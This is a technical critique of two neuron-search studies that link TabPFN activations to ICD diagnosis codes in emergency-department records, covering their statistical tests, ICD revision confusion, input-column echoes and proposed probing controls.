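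The search could not have done worse than the other methods on its own two measures, because it examines every pair, including any that they choose, and keeps the best. Neither of the other methods tries to maximise selectivity, and both look for linear relationships, while mutual information also captures nonlinear ones. The regression on all neurons has the added problem that neighbouring layers are very similar, so it can divide the weight for a concept among several near-copies of one coordinate, and none of them may then stand out.

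The comparison therefore gives no reason to think the search finds better detectors of a diagnosis. A fairer test would measure how well each method's chosen neuron predicts the code in new patients. Testing whether the encoding is localised would also require the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer.

### Two meanings of the letter V

Three of the four neurons in the table are paired with code V, which also appears in many other pairs on the Pareto fronts. Knauer and Rodner interpret V as transport accidents, which is correct for the tenth revision of the ICD. In the ninth revision, codes that begin with V describe circumstances such as a routine examination or long-term use of a drug.

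MIMIC-IV-ED contains both ninth- and tenth-revision ICD codes. US hospitals had to switch to the tenth revision on 1 October 2015, about halfway through the period the records cover. Johnson and colleagues note that a separate column identifies each code's revision. Benes (2023), in *Risk of Duplicate ICD Codes for Orthopedic and Injury Related Research*, found 430 V codes with different meanings in the two revisions. For example, V700 can mean a routine medical examination or a bus driver injured in a collision with a pedestrian or animal. Another 39 duplicates begin with E, which covers external causes of injury in the ninth revision and metabolic disorders in the tenth.

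The public sample of the records, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo 2.2*, contains 16 V codes, all from the ninth revision, and none is a transport accident. They include long-term use of insulin, HIV infection without symptoms, and a cardiac pacemaker. The sample also contains two car collisions, but they have E codes.

Knauer and Rodner don't say how they dealt with the two revisions. Most codes in the ninth revision begin with a digit, so keeping them unchanged would have added up to ten groups at the top level. The study has 24 groups, about as many as the letters of the tenth revision alone would give, so they probably either converted the older codes or dropped them. Conversion is common. For example, *xMICD* (2026), another study of these records, translated all older codes with a standard mapping and found 10,509 different codes for the emergency visits themselves.

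If Knauer and Rodner converted the older codes or used the revision number to remove them, V means transport accidents. If they only removed codes that begin with a digit, V would mix accident victims with patients who have chronic conditions, and in the older records it would include hardly any accidents. Chronic illness would then also easily explain the link between neuron 49 and recent hospital stays. The result for neuron 113 does not have this problem, because the ninth revision has no codes that begin with Q.

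### What ranking fixes in advance

For every code, some neuron has to rank first. It gets a surprisal of 7.74 whether it identifies the code in every patient or has a mutual information barely above that of the other neurons. The only exceptions are ties, where several neurons share a lower score. For example, if a code occurs in a single visit and the researcher sorts the activations into bins of equal size, all neurons tie and get 0.

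The rest of the distribution is fixed too. For a given code, at most a fraction $e^{-s}$ of neurons can have a surprisal of $s$ or more, which is 5% for a surprisal of 3 and 1% for 4.6. Without ties, the average over all neurons is almost exactly 1 for every code. These numbers would be the same for a network with random weights or for diagnoses shuffled among the patients.

We therefore learn nothing about TabPFN from the observation that most neurons are not salient for specific codes. In the earlier example, where random weights spread a signal over 192 neurons, the best neuron had almost 20 times the mutual information of a typical one. The ratio could be far larger in a localised code, and it would be small in a layer without any trace of the diagnosis. Surprisal removes these differences in the ratio, so it cannot help to decide between the accounts. The raw mutual information could,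 but the published results for the four neurons do not include it.

Selectivity is not fixed in the same way, because a neuron can rank high for one code and low for the rest. But it depends on what the other neurons do. Suppose that 24 neurons each identify one letter perfectly and have random ranks for the other 23 letters. This is a localised code in its purest form. Each of these neurons has a surprisal of 7.74 for its own letter and about 1 for each of the others, so its selectivity is typically

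$$\frac{7.74}{7.74 + 23} \approx 0.25.$$

Neuron 62's selectivity of 0.30 is close to this value, but we would see a similar selectivity in any neuron that ranked first for one letter by chance and randomly for the rest.

If the remaining neurons also start to carry information about age, vital signs and the likely outcome, they become better predictors of most letters and push the 24 dedicated neurons down the rankings. The selectivity of the dedicated neurons then rises, although nothing about them has changed. A selectivity of 0.73 therefore means that a neuron ranks high for the letter for congenital malformations and very low for the others, not that 73% of its response concerns congenital malformations.

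### Why selectivity alone decides significance

Knauer and Rodner derived p-values from the assumption that neither neurons nor codes have any preference for each other. In that case a neuron's rank for each code is random, its $\hat p_{ij}$ can be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and its surprisal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its surprisals for $C$ codes then divide its total in the same way as $C - 1$ random cuts divide a stick. The piece at one end is longer than $q$ if all the cuts fall on the remaining part, so

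$$P(\text{selectivity} \ge q) = (1-q)^{C-1}.$$

With 24 codes, a selectivity of 0.73 would require all 23 cuts to fall on the remaining 27% of the stick, which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-14}$.

The p-value for surprisal is simply $\hat p_{ij}$. To combine the two, Knauer and Rodner took the smaller one and multiplied it by the number of tests, a Bonferroni correction:

$$p_{\text{comb}} = \min\bigl(1,\; 2NC \cdot \min(\hat p_{ij},\, (1-q_{ij})^{C-1})\bigr).$$

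Even the top neuron for a code has $\hat p_{ij} = 1/N$. The correction multiplies this by $2NC$ to give $2C$, which is at least 2, so no surprisal can be significant after the correction. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines the result. Their statement that some neurons have "statistically significant saliency and selectivity" is too strong, because the test provides no evidence about saliency.

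The published p-values also don't follow from this formula with 24 codes. The paper does not include the following recalculation, which uses its rounded selectivities:

| Prediction | Published p-value | Formula with 24 codes throughout | 24 codes in the exponent, 5,684 in the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.0000021 | 0.000000009 | 0.0000022 |
| Admission | 0.0057 | 0.000024 | 0.0057 |
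| Death | 0.89 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Critical outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column fits well. Its value for death is slightly off, but a selectivity of 0.5265, which rounds to the published 0.53, would give 0.89. Correcting for all 6,947 codes at the three levels also fits within rounding. With the same number of codes in both places, the formula reproduces the p-values only if that number differs between tasks: about 20 for intensive care, 18 for admission and 16 for death. The most likely explanation is that Knauer and Rodner calculated selectivity among the 24 letters but corrected for a search through thousands of codes, although they do not mention this in the paper.

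Such a correction would be sensible because they searched through all those codes, and it makes the test stricter. If they had used 24 codes throughout, the neuron for death would also have been significant. The neuron for intensive care passes the test either way.

### How an uninformative neuron can look selective

Neuron 113 is the strongest case in the study. Its surprisal of 6.13 equals $\ln(2304/5)$, so it ranks fifth for congenital malformations. Dividing 6.13 by its selectivity of 0.73 gives a total surprisal of 8.4, which leaves about 2.3 for the other 23 letters, an average of 0.1. A surprisal of 0.1 means about 90% of neurons do at least as well. The neuron cannot be among the best 200 for any other letter and must be near the bottom for most of them.

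If its ranks were random, the other 23 letters would add up to about 23, not 2.3. The tiny p-value mostly reflects this deficit. Ranking fifth for a code is not unusual, since five neurons rank fifth or higher for every code. But ranking near the bottom for 23 codes would be extremely unlikely if the ranks were independent.

A neuron's ranks for different diagnoses are very unlikely to be independent. A neuron that tracks age or severity of illness will rank high for many diagnoses, and one that tracks hardly anything about the patient will rank low for nearly all of them. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption among their limitations, citing the links between layers and the hierarchy of codes. Even without those two factors, the assumption would fail because some neurons are more informative than others overall.

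Such an uninformative neuron can look selective if it ranks highly for just one code by chance, which is likely when codes are rare. For example, if 1% of patients have a code and a neuron's average activation is a fifth of a standard deviation higher in these patients, its true mutual information with the code is about 0.0002 nats. With 10,000 visits and ten bins, the estimate for a neuron unrelated to the code would be about 0.00045 nats, give or take 0.0002. The neurons' ranking would then depend largely on chance.

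The code for congenital malformations is probably of this kind, because few adults who come to an emergency department are diagnosed with them. It isn't extremely rare, however, since all 24 letters passed the minimum of 100 occurrences that Knauer and colleagues set in their later search.

After correction for 5,684 codes, a neuron needs a selectivity of at least 0.58 to be significant. If its surprisals for the other letters add up to 2.3, it needs a surprisal of 3.2 for the rare code, which means ranking in the top 4% for that code. Out of 100 such neurons with random ranks for the code, about four would pass, although the test is supposed to give a false positive in at most 5% of entire searches. There would be about a 20% chance that at least one of the 100 ranked fifth or better, as neuron 113 does. If every neuron kept the same rank for all common letters, about 220 of the 2,304 would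 have a low enough total surprisal for those letters to count. The number may be smaller in TabPFN, and copies of a coordinate in neighbouring layers are not independent, so these figures show only that the explanation is realistic.

A neuron dedicated to congenital malformations could have the same scores if the other neurons carried more information about everything else. The raw mutual information and a second sample of patients would distinguish such a neuron from one that got its rank by chance, because a chance rank would rarely recur.

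It does become less likely that neuron 113 carries TabPFN's forecast. A neuron that did should be informative about many diagnoses, and so have low selectivity, since serious illnesses of all kinds lead to intensive care. Neuron 113 is more selective than that. Age is also evidence against this explanation. It was the most important column for predicting both admission and critical outcomes in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that Xie and colleagues trained, yet it is not among the top three columns for any of the four neurons. This evidence is weaker, because Knauer and Rodner calculated the top columns only for patients with the code.

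The other tasks give little evidence of a dedicated neuron. In the benchmark's training data, 94% of the patients with a critical outcome were transferred to intensive care, so predicting a critical outcome is nearly the same as predicting a transfer. But the search found no pair like neuron 113 and Q for the critical outcome. The knee-point rule would have selected such a pair over the one it did select, which has a selectivity of 0.30 and a p-value of 1.00. Knauer and Rodner suggest that deaths depend on several interacting factors, whereas referral policies largely determine who is admitted or goes to intensive care. That might explain the result for deaths, but not the result for critical outcomes, which are almost all transfers to intensive care.

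Code V is no more consistent, appearing in three tasks with a different coordinate each time (49, 78 and 62). TabPFN's activations depend on the labelled visits it receives and on the random vectors it adds to the columns, so a concept could conceivably move from one coordinate to another between runs. An auditor would then have to search for the neuron again for every new set of labelled patients. But chance would produce the same changes, and the published scores don't rule it out.

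## The second search with a different measure

In their later search, Knauer and colleagues dropped the ranking and scored each neuron by how much its activation reduces the uncertainty about a code. They also replaced the formula for p-values with a test that shuffles the patient records. These changes fix most of the faults in the first search. Again only a few neurons stood out, but they were linked to different codes than before, and each of those codes matches a column that TabPFN receives as input.

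ConceptTracer, an interactive application, computes the scores for every pair of neuron and code. Users can view the significant pairs for the whole network, one layer, one neuron or one code.

### Model, visits and codes

Knauer and colleagues name the model only by its software version, 6.3.2, but its 24 layers and vectors of 192 numbers identify it as TabPFN-2.5. TabPFN-3 also has 24 layers, but its vectors have 512 numbers, as Gong and colleagues report. The search covered 24 × 192 = 4,608 neurons.

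Removing the overlapping patients and the visits without a diagnosis code, and balancing the classes, left 352 labelled visits for predicting death, 1,318 for intensive care, 1,498 for the critical outcome and 7,512 for admission. TabPFN's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85.

The paper doesn't specify which visits the activations come from, but they almost certainly come from the test visits. The 352 labelled visits for predicting death are too few. With at most nine codes each, they contain at most 3,168 codes in total, while the 354 lowest-level codes, each occurring at least 100 times, require at least 35,400.

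### Saliency without ranks

Saliency is now the normalised mutual information between a neuron's activation and a code, which runs from 0 to 1. There are several ways to normalise, and Knauer and colleagues don't say which they used. The simplest is to divide by the code's entropy,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{I(A_i;B_j)}{H(B_j)},$$

so that saliency is the share of the uncertainty about the code that the neuron removes. In the earlier shock example, the neuron removed 0.044 of 0.325 nats, which gives a saliency of 0.14. If no neuron carries any information about a code, all of them now score close to zero, whereas ranking gave one of them the maximum.

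Selectivity is still the share of a neuron's total saliency that falls on one code, calculated separately for each level of the ICD. A neuron linked equally to all codes would have a selectivity of 1/24 ≈ 0.042 for each letter, 1/282 ≈ 0.0035 for each middle-level code and 1/354 ≈ 0.0028 for each lowest-level code. The significant pairs therefore formed two clusters, with letters at higher selectivity and narrower codes at lower. Knauer and colleagues attribute this gap to the normalisation, so it is not evidence that TabPFN represents broad categories better than narrow ones.

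Multiplying selectivity by the number of codes makes the levels comparable. A selectivity of 0.10 for a letter is 2.4 times the even share, but 0.03 for a middle-level code is 8.5 times. The Pareto fronts use the unadjusted values, which puts narrow codes at a disadvantage. As long as the clusters don't overlap in selectivity, a narrow code can be on the front only if its neuron is more salient than the neuron for any letter.

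### Shuffling the patient records

The new test compares the real scores with scores from data in which any link between neurons and codes is accidental:

1. Keep the activations as they are, and give each visit the complete set of codes from another, randomly chosen visit.
2. Recalculate saliency and selectivity for every pair of neuron and code.
3. Record the largest saliency and the largest selectivity among all pairs.
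4. Repeat this many times. The corrected p-value for a real saliency is the share of shuffles in which the largest saliency was at least as high. Selectivity gets its own p-value in the same way.
5. Combine the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. In the first search, this meant taking the smaller one and multiplying it by the number of tests, which would now be two.

Step 1 removes the assumption that codes are independent of each other and that neurons are too. The same shuffle applies to all codes, so depression and alcohol abuse still occur together as often as before, and every patient with R570 still has R57 and R. The activations also keep their correlations, including those between neighbouring layers. This matters for cases like neuron 113 in the first search, which got its tiny p-value mainly by ranking near the bottom for 23 letters. All neurons are uninformative in shuffled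 data, so the test measures how often an uninformative neuron looks selective by chance. Shuffled codes are also as rare as the real ones, so the comparison includes the noise from rare codes.

Taking the maximum in step 3 corrects for the number of pairs. A saliency can still be significant after this correction, which was not possible with the one Knauer and Rodner used. Near-copies of a coordinate in neighbouring layers make the test only slightly stricter, because they get nearly the same score in each shuffle and hardly raise the largest value. Step 5 then only has to correct for testing two measures.

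However, the last step can let through a pair that stands out on only one measure. Suppose only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach a pair's saliency anywhere, while 400 reach its selectivity. The p-values are 0.003 and 0.4, and the combined value is 0.006, so the pair passes although its selectivity is unremarkable. If Knauer and colleagues combined the p-values as in the first search, the neurons they call "significantly salient and selective" may include some that are only one of the two.

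A single threshold is also much harder to pass for common codes than for rare ones. If the researchers used all 88,287 test visits, sorted activations into ten bins and divided by the code's entropy, a neuron with no link to a code would have an average saliency of about 0.006 for a code that occurs 100 times, but only about 0.0001 for one that occurs in 15% of visits. The largest saliency produced by chance, which sets the threshold, would come from the rare codes and be roughly 0.025. To pass, a neuron would need a correlation of about 0.15 with the common code, although 0.03 would be clearly above chance if the researchers tested that code alone. Many neurons may therefore carry some information about a common diagnosis without counting as significant.

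The test is still too lenient because it treats visits as interchangeable, but the 88,287 test visits come from only 65,169 patients. A patient who comes in five times will often have similar input values and the same chronic diagnoses each time, so those visits provide less independent evidence than five visits from different patients. Shuffling whole patients instead of visits would reduce this problem.

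### Which neurons and codes stood out

Fewer than 1% of the neurons, at most 46 of 4,608, were significant. These may not all be separate detectors, because a single coordinate that stayed linked to a code through all 24 layers would count as 24 neurons. Unlike the sparse pattern in the first search, this result was not fixed in advance. The count could have been zero if the network held no trace of the diagnoses, or in the thousands if it spread age or severity across many neurons.

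These codes appeared on the Pareto fronts:

| Prediction | Letters | Narrower codes |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | C (cancers), I (diseases of the circulatory system) | E66 (obesity), E87 (fluid, electrolyte and acid-base disorders other than dehydration) |
| Intensive care within 12 hours | F (mental and behavioural disorders) | F32 (depressive episode) |
| Critical outcome | F | F32 |
| Admission to hospital | F | F32, I50 (heart failure) |

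The pairs came from early, middle and late layers, and Knauer and colleagues again suggest that TabPFN may not concentrate concepts in any particular layer. But a few pairs per task can't establish that significant neurons are spread evenly across layers.

Knauer and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the two methods that use logistic regression to pick one neuron per code. These methods found part of each front but missed the most selective pairs. They conclude that finding the best pairs requires an exhaustive search. As in the first search, this is true by definition when pairs are judged by their own two scores.

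### Comparing the two searches

| | Knauer and Rodner | Knauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 2, 2,304 neurons | Version 2.5, 4,608 neurons |
| Labelled visits | 512 to 10,000 | 352 to 7,512 |
| Patients in both labelled and test data | Kept | Removed |
| Codes (lowest, middle, letter) | 5,684, 1,239, 24 | 354, 282, 24 |
| Saliency | Surprisal of the neuron's rank | Normalised mutual information |
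| Model of chance | Independent random ranks | Shuffled records |
| Codes | Q, V | C, E66, E87, F, F32, I, I50 |

Few neurons stand out in either search, but the results otherwise differ. Congenital malformations (Q) and transport accidents (V) are absent from the new fronts, although both were among the 24 candidates. The lists in the last row are not fully comparable, because Q and V come from the single best pair for each task, while the newer list covers the whole fronts. But V also appeared in many of the other pairs on the older fronts, so its absence is still striking.

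We would expect Q and V to disappear if the ranking had produced them. However, the model, the labelled visits and the test all changed at once, and any of these changes could explain the disappearance. Researchers could isolate the effect of the new scores by calculating them on the activations from the first search, without running TabPFN again.

The newer results are at least more consistent with one another. F and F32 appear for three of the four predictions. The fronts for intensive care and the critical outcome agree, as they should for two nearly identical tasks, whereas the first search gave them different letters. However, all four tasks use largely the same test patients and input columns, so the three results are not independent confirmations.

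### The 64 input columns

The table that TabPFN receives already contains many diagnoses. Xie and colleagues took the ICD codes from each patient's hospital stays, for example over the past five years, and grouped them into the conditions of the Charlson and Elixhauser indices, two standard lists for describing how ill a patient already is. The two lists overlap, and the benchmark has one column for each distinct condition:

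| Group | Columns |
|---|---|
| Patient (2) | Age, sex |
| Earlier care (9) | Emergency visits, hospital stays and intensive care stays, each over the past month, three months and year |
| Triage (8) | Temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, pain, urgency level |
| Main complaint (10) | Chest pain, abdominal pain, headache, shortness of breath, back pain, cough, nausea or vomiting, fever or chills, fainting, dizziness |
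| Charlson conditions (17) | Heart attack, heart failure, peripheral vascular disease, stroke, dementia, chronic lung disease, rheumatic disease, peptic ulcer, mild liver disease, severe liver disease, diabetes with and without complications, paralysis, kidney disease, cancer, metastatic cancer, HIV |
| Further Elixhauser conditions (18) | Arrhythmia, heart valve disease, disorders of the pulmonary circulation, hypertension with and without complications, other neurological disorders, hypothyroidism, lymphoma, clotting disorders, obesity, weight loss, fluid and electrolyte disorders, anaemia from blood loss, deficiency anaemia, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, psychoses, depression |

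All four narrower codes on the fronts have a direct counterpart here: obesity for E66, fluid and electrolyte disorders for E87, depression for F32 and heart failure for I50. The three letters each have several counterparts. For example, F covers dementia, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, psychoses and depression.

This is weak evidence in the case of the letters, because around half of all letters have a matching column, but it is stronger for the narrower codes. Many emergency diagnoses are injuries or symptoms, so probably well under half of the 282 middle-level codes have a counterpart among the existing conditions. Even if half did, the chance that four codes picked at random would all have a counterpart is only 1 in 16.

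The columns and the labels record diagnoses from different visits. Johnson and colleagues explain that the emergency department's diagnoses form a separate set from those of a hospital stay. The depression column records a diagnosis from an earlier stay, while the label F32 records one that coders assigned for the current emergency visit. But depression, obesity and heart failure tend to last or return, so the earlier diagnosis predicts the later one well.

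A neuron could therefore be linked to F32 only because it tracks the depression column. It would be a localised code for an input value, and TabPFN would not have had to infer depression from other inputs. The neuron would be of little use to an auditor, since SHAP values for the depression column can already show whether a prediction relies on that column.

A plain echo of the input columns does not explain all the results. The table also has columns for chest pain and abdominal pain, which are the main complaint in 7% and 11.5% of visits, and both symptoms have matching ICD codes (R07 and R10). An echo should link some neurons to these codes, but neither code is on a front. This may be because TabPFN passes on some columns more strongly than others, or because a neuron that follows chest pain is also linked to several heart diseases and so loses selectivity. An echo also cannot explain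 the first search's results, because no column records congenital malformations or transport accidents.

### Two neurons up close

Knauer and colleagues describe two neurons in more detail, both from fronts for predicting death. Neuron 162 in layer 0, the first of 24 layers, is linked to E87, which includes abnormal sodium and potassium levels. For E86, which covers dehydration and related fluid loss, the neuron's saliency is 0.12 lower and its selectivity 0.03 lower than for E87. Both codes belong to the input column for fluid and electrolyte disorders. Knauer and colleagues suggest that TabPFN may distinguish conditions that the column combines.

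These two differences also show how strongly the neuron prefers E87. Selectivity is saliency divided by the neuron's total saliency, so the total must be about 0.12/0.03 = 4, an average of 0.014 across the 282 codes. Allowing for rounding, the neuron's saliency for E87 is at least seven times its average.

But the input column alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of all patients have a fluid or electrolyte disorder on record from an earlier stay, compared with 50% of patients who now have E87 and 20% of those who now have E86. This difference is plausible because electrolyte problems often come from lasting kidney or heart disease, while a stomach infection can dehydrate a healthy person. If each code occurs in 2% of visits, the column has a saliency of 0.11 for E87 and 0.01 for E86. A neuron that copied the column would show a gap of 0.10 without distinguishing between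 the two conditions.

The neuron's position also supports this explanation. By the end of the first layer, the target vector has collected information from the other columns only once. TabPFN could have combined the column with kidney disease or heart failure by then, but it has had little opportunity to compute anything more complex.

Neuron 145 in layer 22, the second to last, is linked to the letter I, which covers all diseases of the circulatory system. Among patients with this letter, arrhythmia and hypertension are two of the four input columns that share the most mutual information with the neuron. Knauer and colleagues interpret this as integration, meaning that TabPFN combines related inputs into a broader concept of circulatory disease.

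The calculation doesn't support that interpretation well. A neuron that perfectly represented circulatory disease would have the same activation for every patient with the letter I, so within this group it would have no mutual information with any column. Neuron 145 varies with arrhythmia or hypertension among these patients, so it distinguishes some circulatory patients from others, which a pure signal for the whole category would not do. It may still combine several columns, but data from circulatory patients alone can't show that.

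Neuron 145 might also encode TabPFN's prediction. It is near the end of the network, where the target vector has to contain the model's estimate of the patient's risk of death. Circulatory diseases and cancers are leading causes of death, and their letters, I and C, are the two on the front for this task. F, the letter for psychiatric diagnoses, could be on the other fronts for a similar reason. If patients with these diagnoses rarely need intensive care, a neuron that tracks the risk of transfer to intensive care would have unusually low activations for them, and mutual information does not distinguish between low and high activations.

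### Controls that would settle the question

To test for an echo, researchers could calculate the same scores for the 64 input columns and TabPFN's final forecast, treating each as a neuron and using the same visits and codes. If the depression column is as salient and selective for F32 as the best neuron, the search has only rediscovered an input. A tie would be good evidence for an echo because the comparison favours the neurons, since a high score is more likely to turn up among 4,608 neurons than among 65 alternatives.

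If a neuron clearly outperformed the best individual column, that would mean it combines several inputs. With the labelled visits fixed, TabPFN calculates each activation from the patient's 64 columns, so an activation can't contain more information about a code than all the columns together. It can contain more than any one column, for example by combining earlier depression with normal vital signs and no physical complaint.

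Even then, the combination might not come from anything TabPFN learned. Attention and the feed-forward parts mix the columns into the target vector even if the weights are random, and among thousands of random mixtures, some will match a diagnosis better than any single column does. Researchers would therefore need to run the same search on several untrained copies of TabPFN, each with different random weights. If the trained network's best neurons match the diagnosis in new patients better than both the raw columns and the untrained copies' best neurons do, pretraining has contributed to that match.

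Knauer and colleagues report neither control. For future work they propose partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several variables have about a concept into parts unique to one variable, shared between variables, or available only from their combination. Applied to a neuron and its matching input column, this would test whether the neuron merely echoes the column. If all of the neuron's information about F32 is shared with the depression column, the neuron adds nothing. A simpler test needs only the existing scores. It would use only patients with no earlier diagnosis of depression, for whom the column is always zero, and check whether the neuron still separates those who now have F32 from those who don't.

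## Reading diagnoses from a whole layer at once

Both searches scored one neuron at a time, so neither could distinguish a diagnosis that TabPFN encodes across many neurons from one that it does not encode. In either case, no single neuron stands out. Finding many neurons weakly linked to shock would not show that TabPFN encodes shock, because a heart rate signal spread over the same neurons would produce the same weak links.

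Neurons can also encode a diagnosis jointly when each one alone is almost uncorrelated with it. Suppose neuron A holds the patient's age, scaled to a standard deviation of 3, plus 1 if the patient is in shock. Neuron B holds only the scaled age. If 10% of patients are in shock, regardless of age, A has a correlation of only 0.1 with shock and B has none. But A − B is 1 for every patient in shock and 0 for everyone else.

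A probe can find such combinations because it reads all the neurons together. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a diagnosis from the activations $x_1, \dots, x_{192}$ as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{192} x_{192})}}.$$

The researcher fits the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ on patients whose codes are known, then tests the probe on other patients. TabPFN's own weights don't change. In the example, the probe would have a large positive weight on A and an equally large negative weight on B.

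### Limiting the number of neurons

An accurate probe shows that the diagnosis can be read from the layer, but not how many neurons are needed to read it. To find out, researchers can use a sparse probe, which has at most $k$ nonzero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the grammatical role of a word, and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1.

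Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 192 neurons has about 55 million different sets of four. For larger $k$, Gurnee and colleagues therefore fitted a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

They found that several neurons in early layers each seemed to detect the phrase "social security", but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. In middle layers, some single neurons responded to broad properties, such as whether a text was in French. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, although some properties showed no such trend.

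A property that takes several neurons to detect may be a collection of narrower properties, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom a model might represent with one neuron per sport. The ICD letter F, which covers psychiatric diagnoses, could work the same way in TabPFN, with separate neurons for depression, alcohol abuse and psychosis. A probe using one neuron would then miss most patients with an F code, while a probe using a handful would do well. Researchers can tell this case from a distributed representation by looking at individual patients. With separate neurons, a patient who has only depression activates one of them, whereas in a distributed representation many neurons shift a little.

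Gurnee and colleagues probed the units inside the feed-forward networks, whereas the TabPFN searches probed the running vector. The parameter counts that Balef and colleagues list imply 768 feed-forward units per layer in TabPFN version 2 and 384 in version 2.5. A localised code is more likely in these units than in the running vector, so they are worth searching separately. So far, the only sparse probing of diagnosis codes in TabPFN has been the single-neuron baselines in the two searches.

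### The curve that each account predicts

The most informative experiment would fit probes with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 192 neurons of a layer, and plot each probe's AUC on new patients against the number of neurons. What the curve should look like can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that the neurons vary independently and normally, and that $d_i$ is the difference in neuron $i$'s average activation between patients with and without the diagnosis, in standard deviations. The best linear probe on a set of neurons then has

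$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the sum covers the neurons in the set. The table applies this formula to a layer that encodes a diagnosis with an AUC of 0.90, and to one that holds only heart rate, which predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.70.

| What the layer holds | 1 neuron | 4 | 16 | 64 | 192 |
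|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in one neuron | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Diagnosis along a random direction | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Diagnosis spread evenly | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Only heart rate, in one neuron | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only heart rate, along a random direction | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Scores based on a single neuron can rank a layer that holds only heart rate (0.70) above a layer that encodes the diagnosis along a random direction (0.61). A probe that reads the whole layer correctly ranks the layer that encodes the diagnosis higher.

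The shape of the curve shows how concentrated the signal is but does not identify it, because heart rate and a diagnosis can each produce a flat or a rising curve. To identify the signal, a researcher has to compare the height of the curve with how well heart rate and the other inputs predict the diagnosis by themselves.

Superposition usually gives a rising curve too, but interference should make a linear probe level off below a nonlinear one on the same neurons.

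Real curves will probably bend earlier than those in the table, because TabPFN's neurons are far from independent. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of each layer in version 2, a count of separate patterns of variation that gives weak ones less weight. Averaged over 49 tables, it was between 10 and 42. If a layer had exactly 20 patterns, mixed at random over its 192 neurons, any 20 neurons would almost certainly be enough to reconstruct the other 172, so the curve would reach its maximum at 20 neurons even though none of them was special. The rotation test would reveal this, because the curve would look much the same on the rotated axes.

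### Controls for the curve

Three more comparisons are necessary before a high curve counts as evidence that TabPFN encodes a diagnosis.

**Raw inputs.** The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the 64 input columns, and to the columns together with TabPFN's forecast. TabPFN cannot add information to these columns, but it can make a diagnosis easier for a probe to read. For example, if shock depends on a fast pulse combined with low blood pressure, a linear probe on the raw columns can only take a weighted sum of the two, while a layer might already represent their combination. A higher AUC on the activations than on the columns would suggest that TabPFN has made the diagnosis easier to read.

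**Shuffled labels.** The researcher shuffles the codes, as in the second search, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons. This shows how much of the accuracy comes from overfitting, a serious risk for rare codes. If a code occurs 100 times and half the cases are kept for testing, the training set has 50 cases and 50 matched patients without the code. A linear probe with 192 weights can fit those 100 patients perfectly even if the layer contains no trace of the diagnosis. On new patients, a probe trained on shuffled codes should have an AUC of about 0.5. As before, the training and test visits must come from different patients.

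**Untrained network.** A probe needs the same comparison with random weights as the neuron search. Biloš and colleagues include this control in their protocol.

The choice of comparison patients affects all of these results. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe trained to tell politicians from random words may find a signal for people in general. Similarly, a probe that separates patients in shock from everyone else in the emergency department may detect only severe illness. A better comparison group would be patients who are equally ill for other reasons, such as severe pneumonia.

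There appears to be no published curve of this kind for ICD codes in TabPFN. Knauer and Rodner fitted a logistic regression on all neurons, and its accuracy would be the right-hand end of a curve for the whole network, but they did not report it.

### What probes have read from tabular models

Published probes of tabular models have looked for simpler quantities than diagnoses. Gupta and colleagues used tables with known formulas so that they could check for each quantity in the formula. From about layer 6 of TabPFN version 2, a linear probe could read the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ when $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, and the product $a \cdot b$ when $z = a \cdot b + c$. They could read the answer $z$ from the target vector by layer 5. When they instead applied TabPFN's own output step to the earlier layers, it gave the right answer only from about layer 8. TabPFN therefore seems to encode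 the answer several layers before the answer is in the form that the output step requires.

The probe does not establish Gupta and colleagues' view that the product is an intermediate step, calculated before TabPFN adds $c$. They could also read $c$ from the target vector by layer 5, and $a \cdot b$ equals $z - c$. If a linear probe can read both $z$ and $c$, it can also read the product, whether or not TabPFN ever calculated it separately. The same is true of diagnoses. If shock is roughly a weighted sum of pulse, blood pressure and predicted risk, a linear probe can read shock from any layer that holds those three values.

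They also found that probes with extra hidden layers did worse, and took this as evidence that the encoding is linear. But a more complex probe can represent everything a linear one can, so a lower score more likely reflects overfitting or difficulty training it.

Balef and colleagues probed six tabular models, including TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5, on 49 tables with a yes-or-no outcome. They trained a logistic regression to predict the outcome from one layer and applied it to the others. Probes worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it. One would expect this if later layers keep the information from earlier ones in a similar format and add to it.

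However, these models are built to predict the outcome, so information about it should persist, while other information may not. In the arithmetic tables, the coefficients and the product became harder to read in the last layer. A diagnosis that matters little for the forecast could fade in the same way, and a curve drawn only for the final layer might not show it.

Most of the information about the outcome is already present in the early layers. In TabPFN-3, Gong and colleagues fitted a separate readout to each layer and found that average accuracy on 72 tables rose only from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23, the last one.

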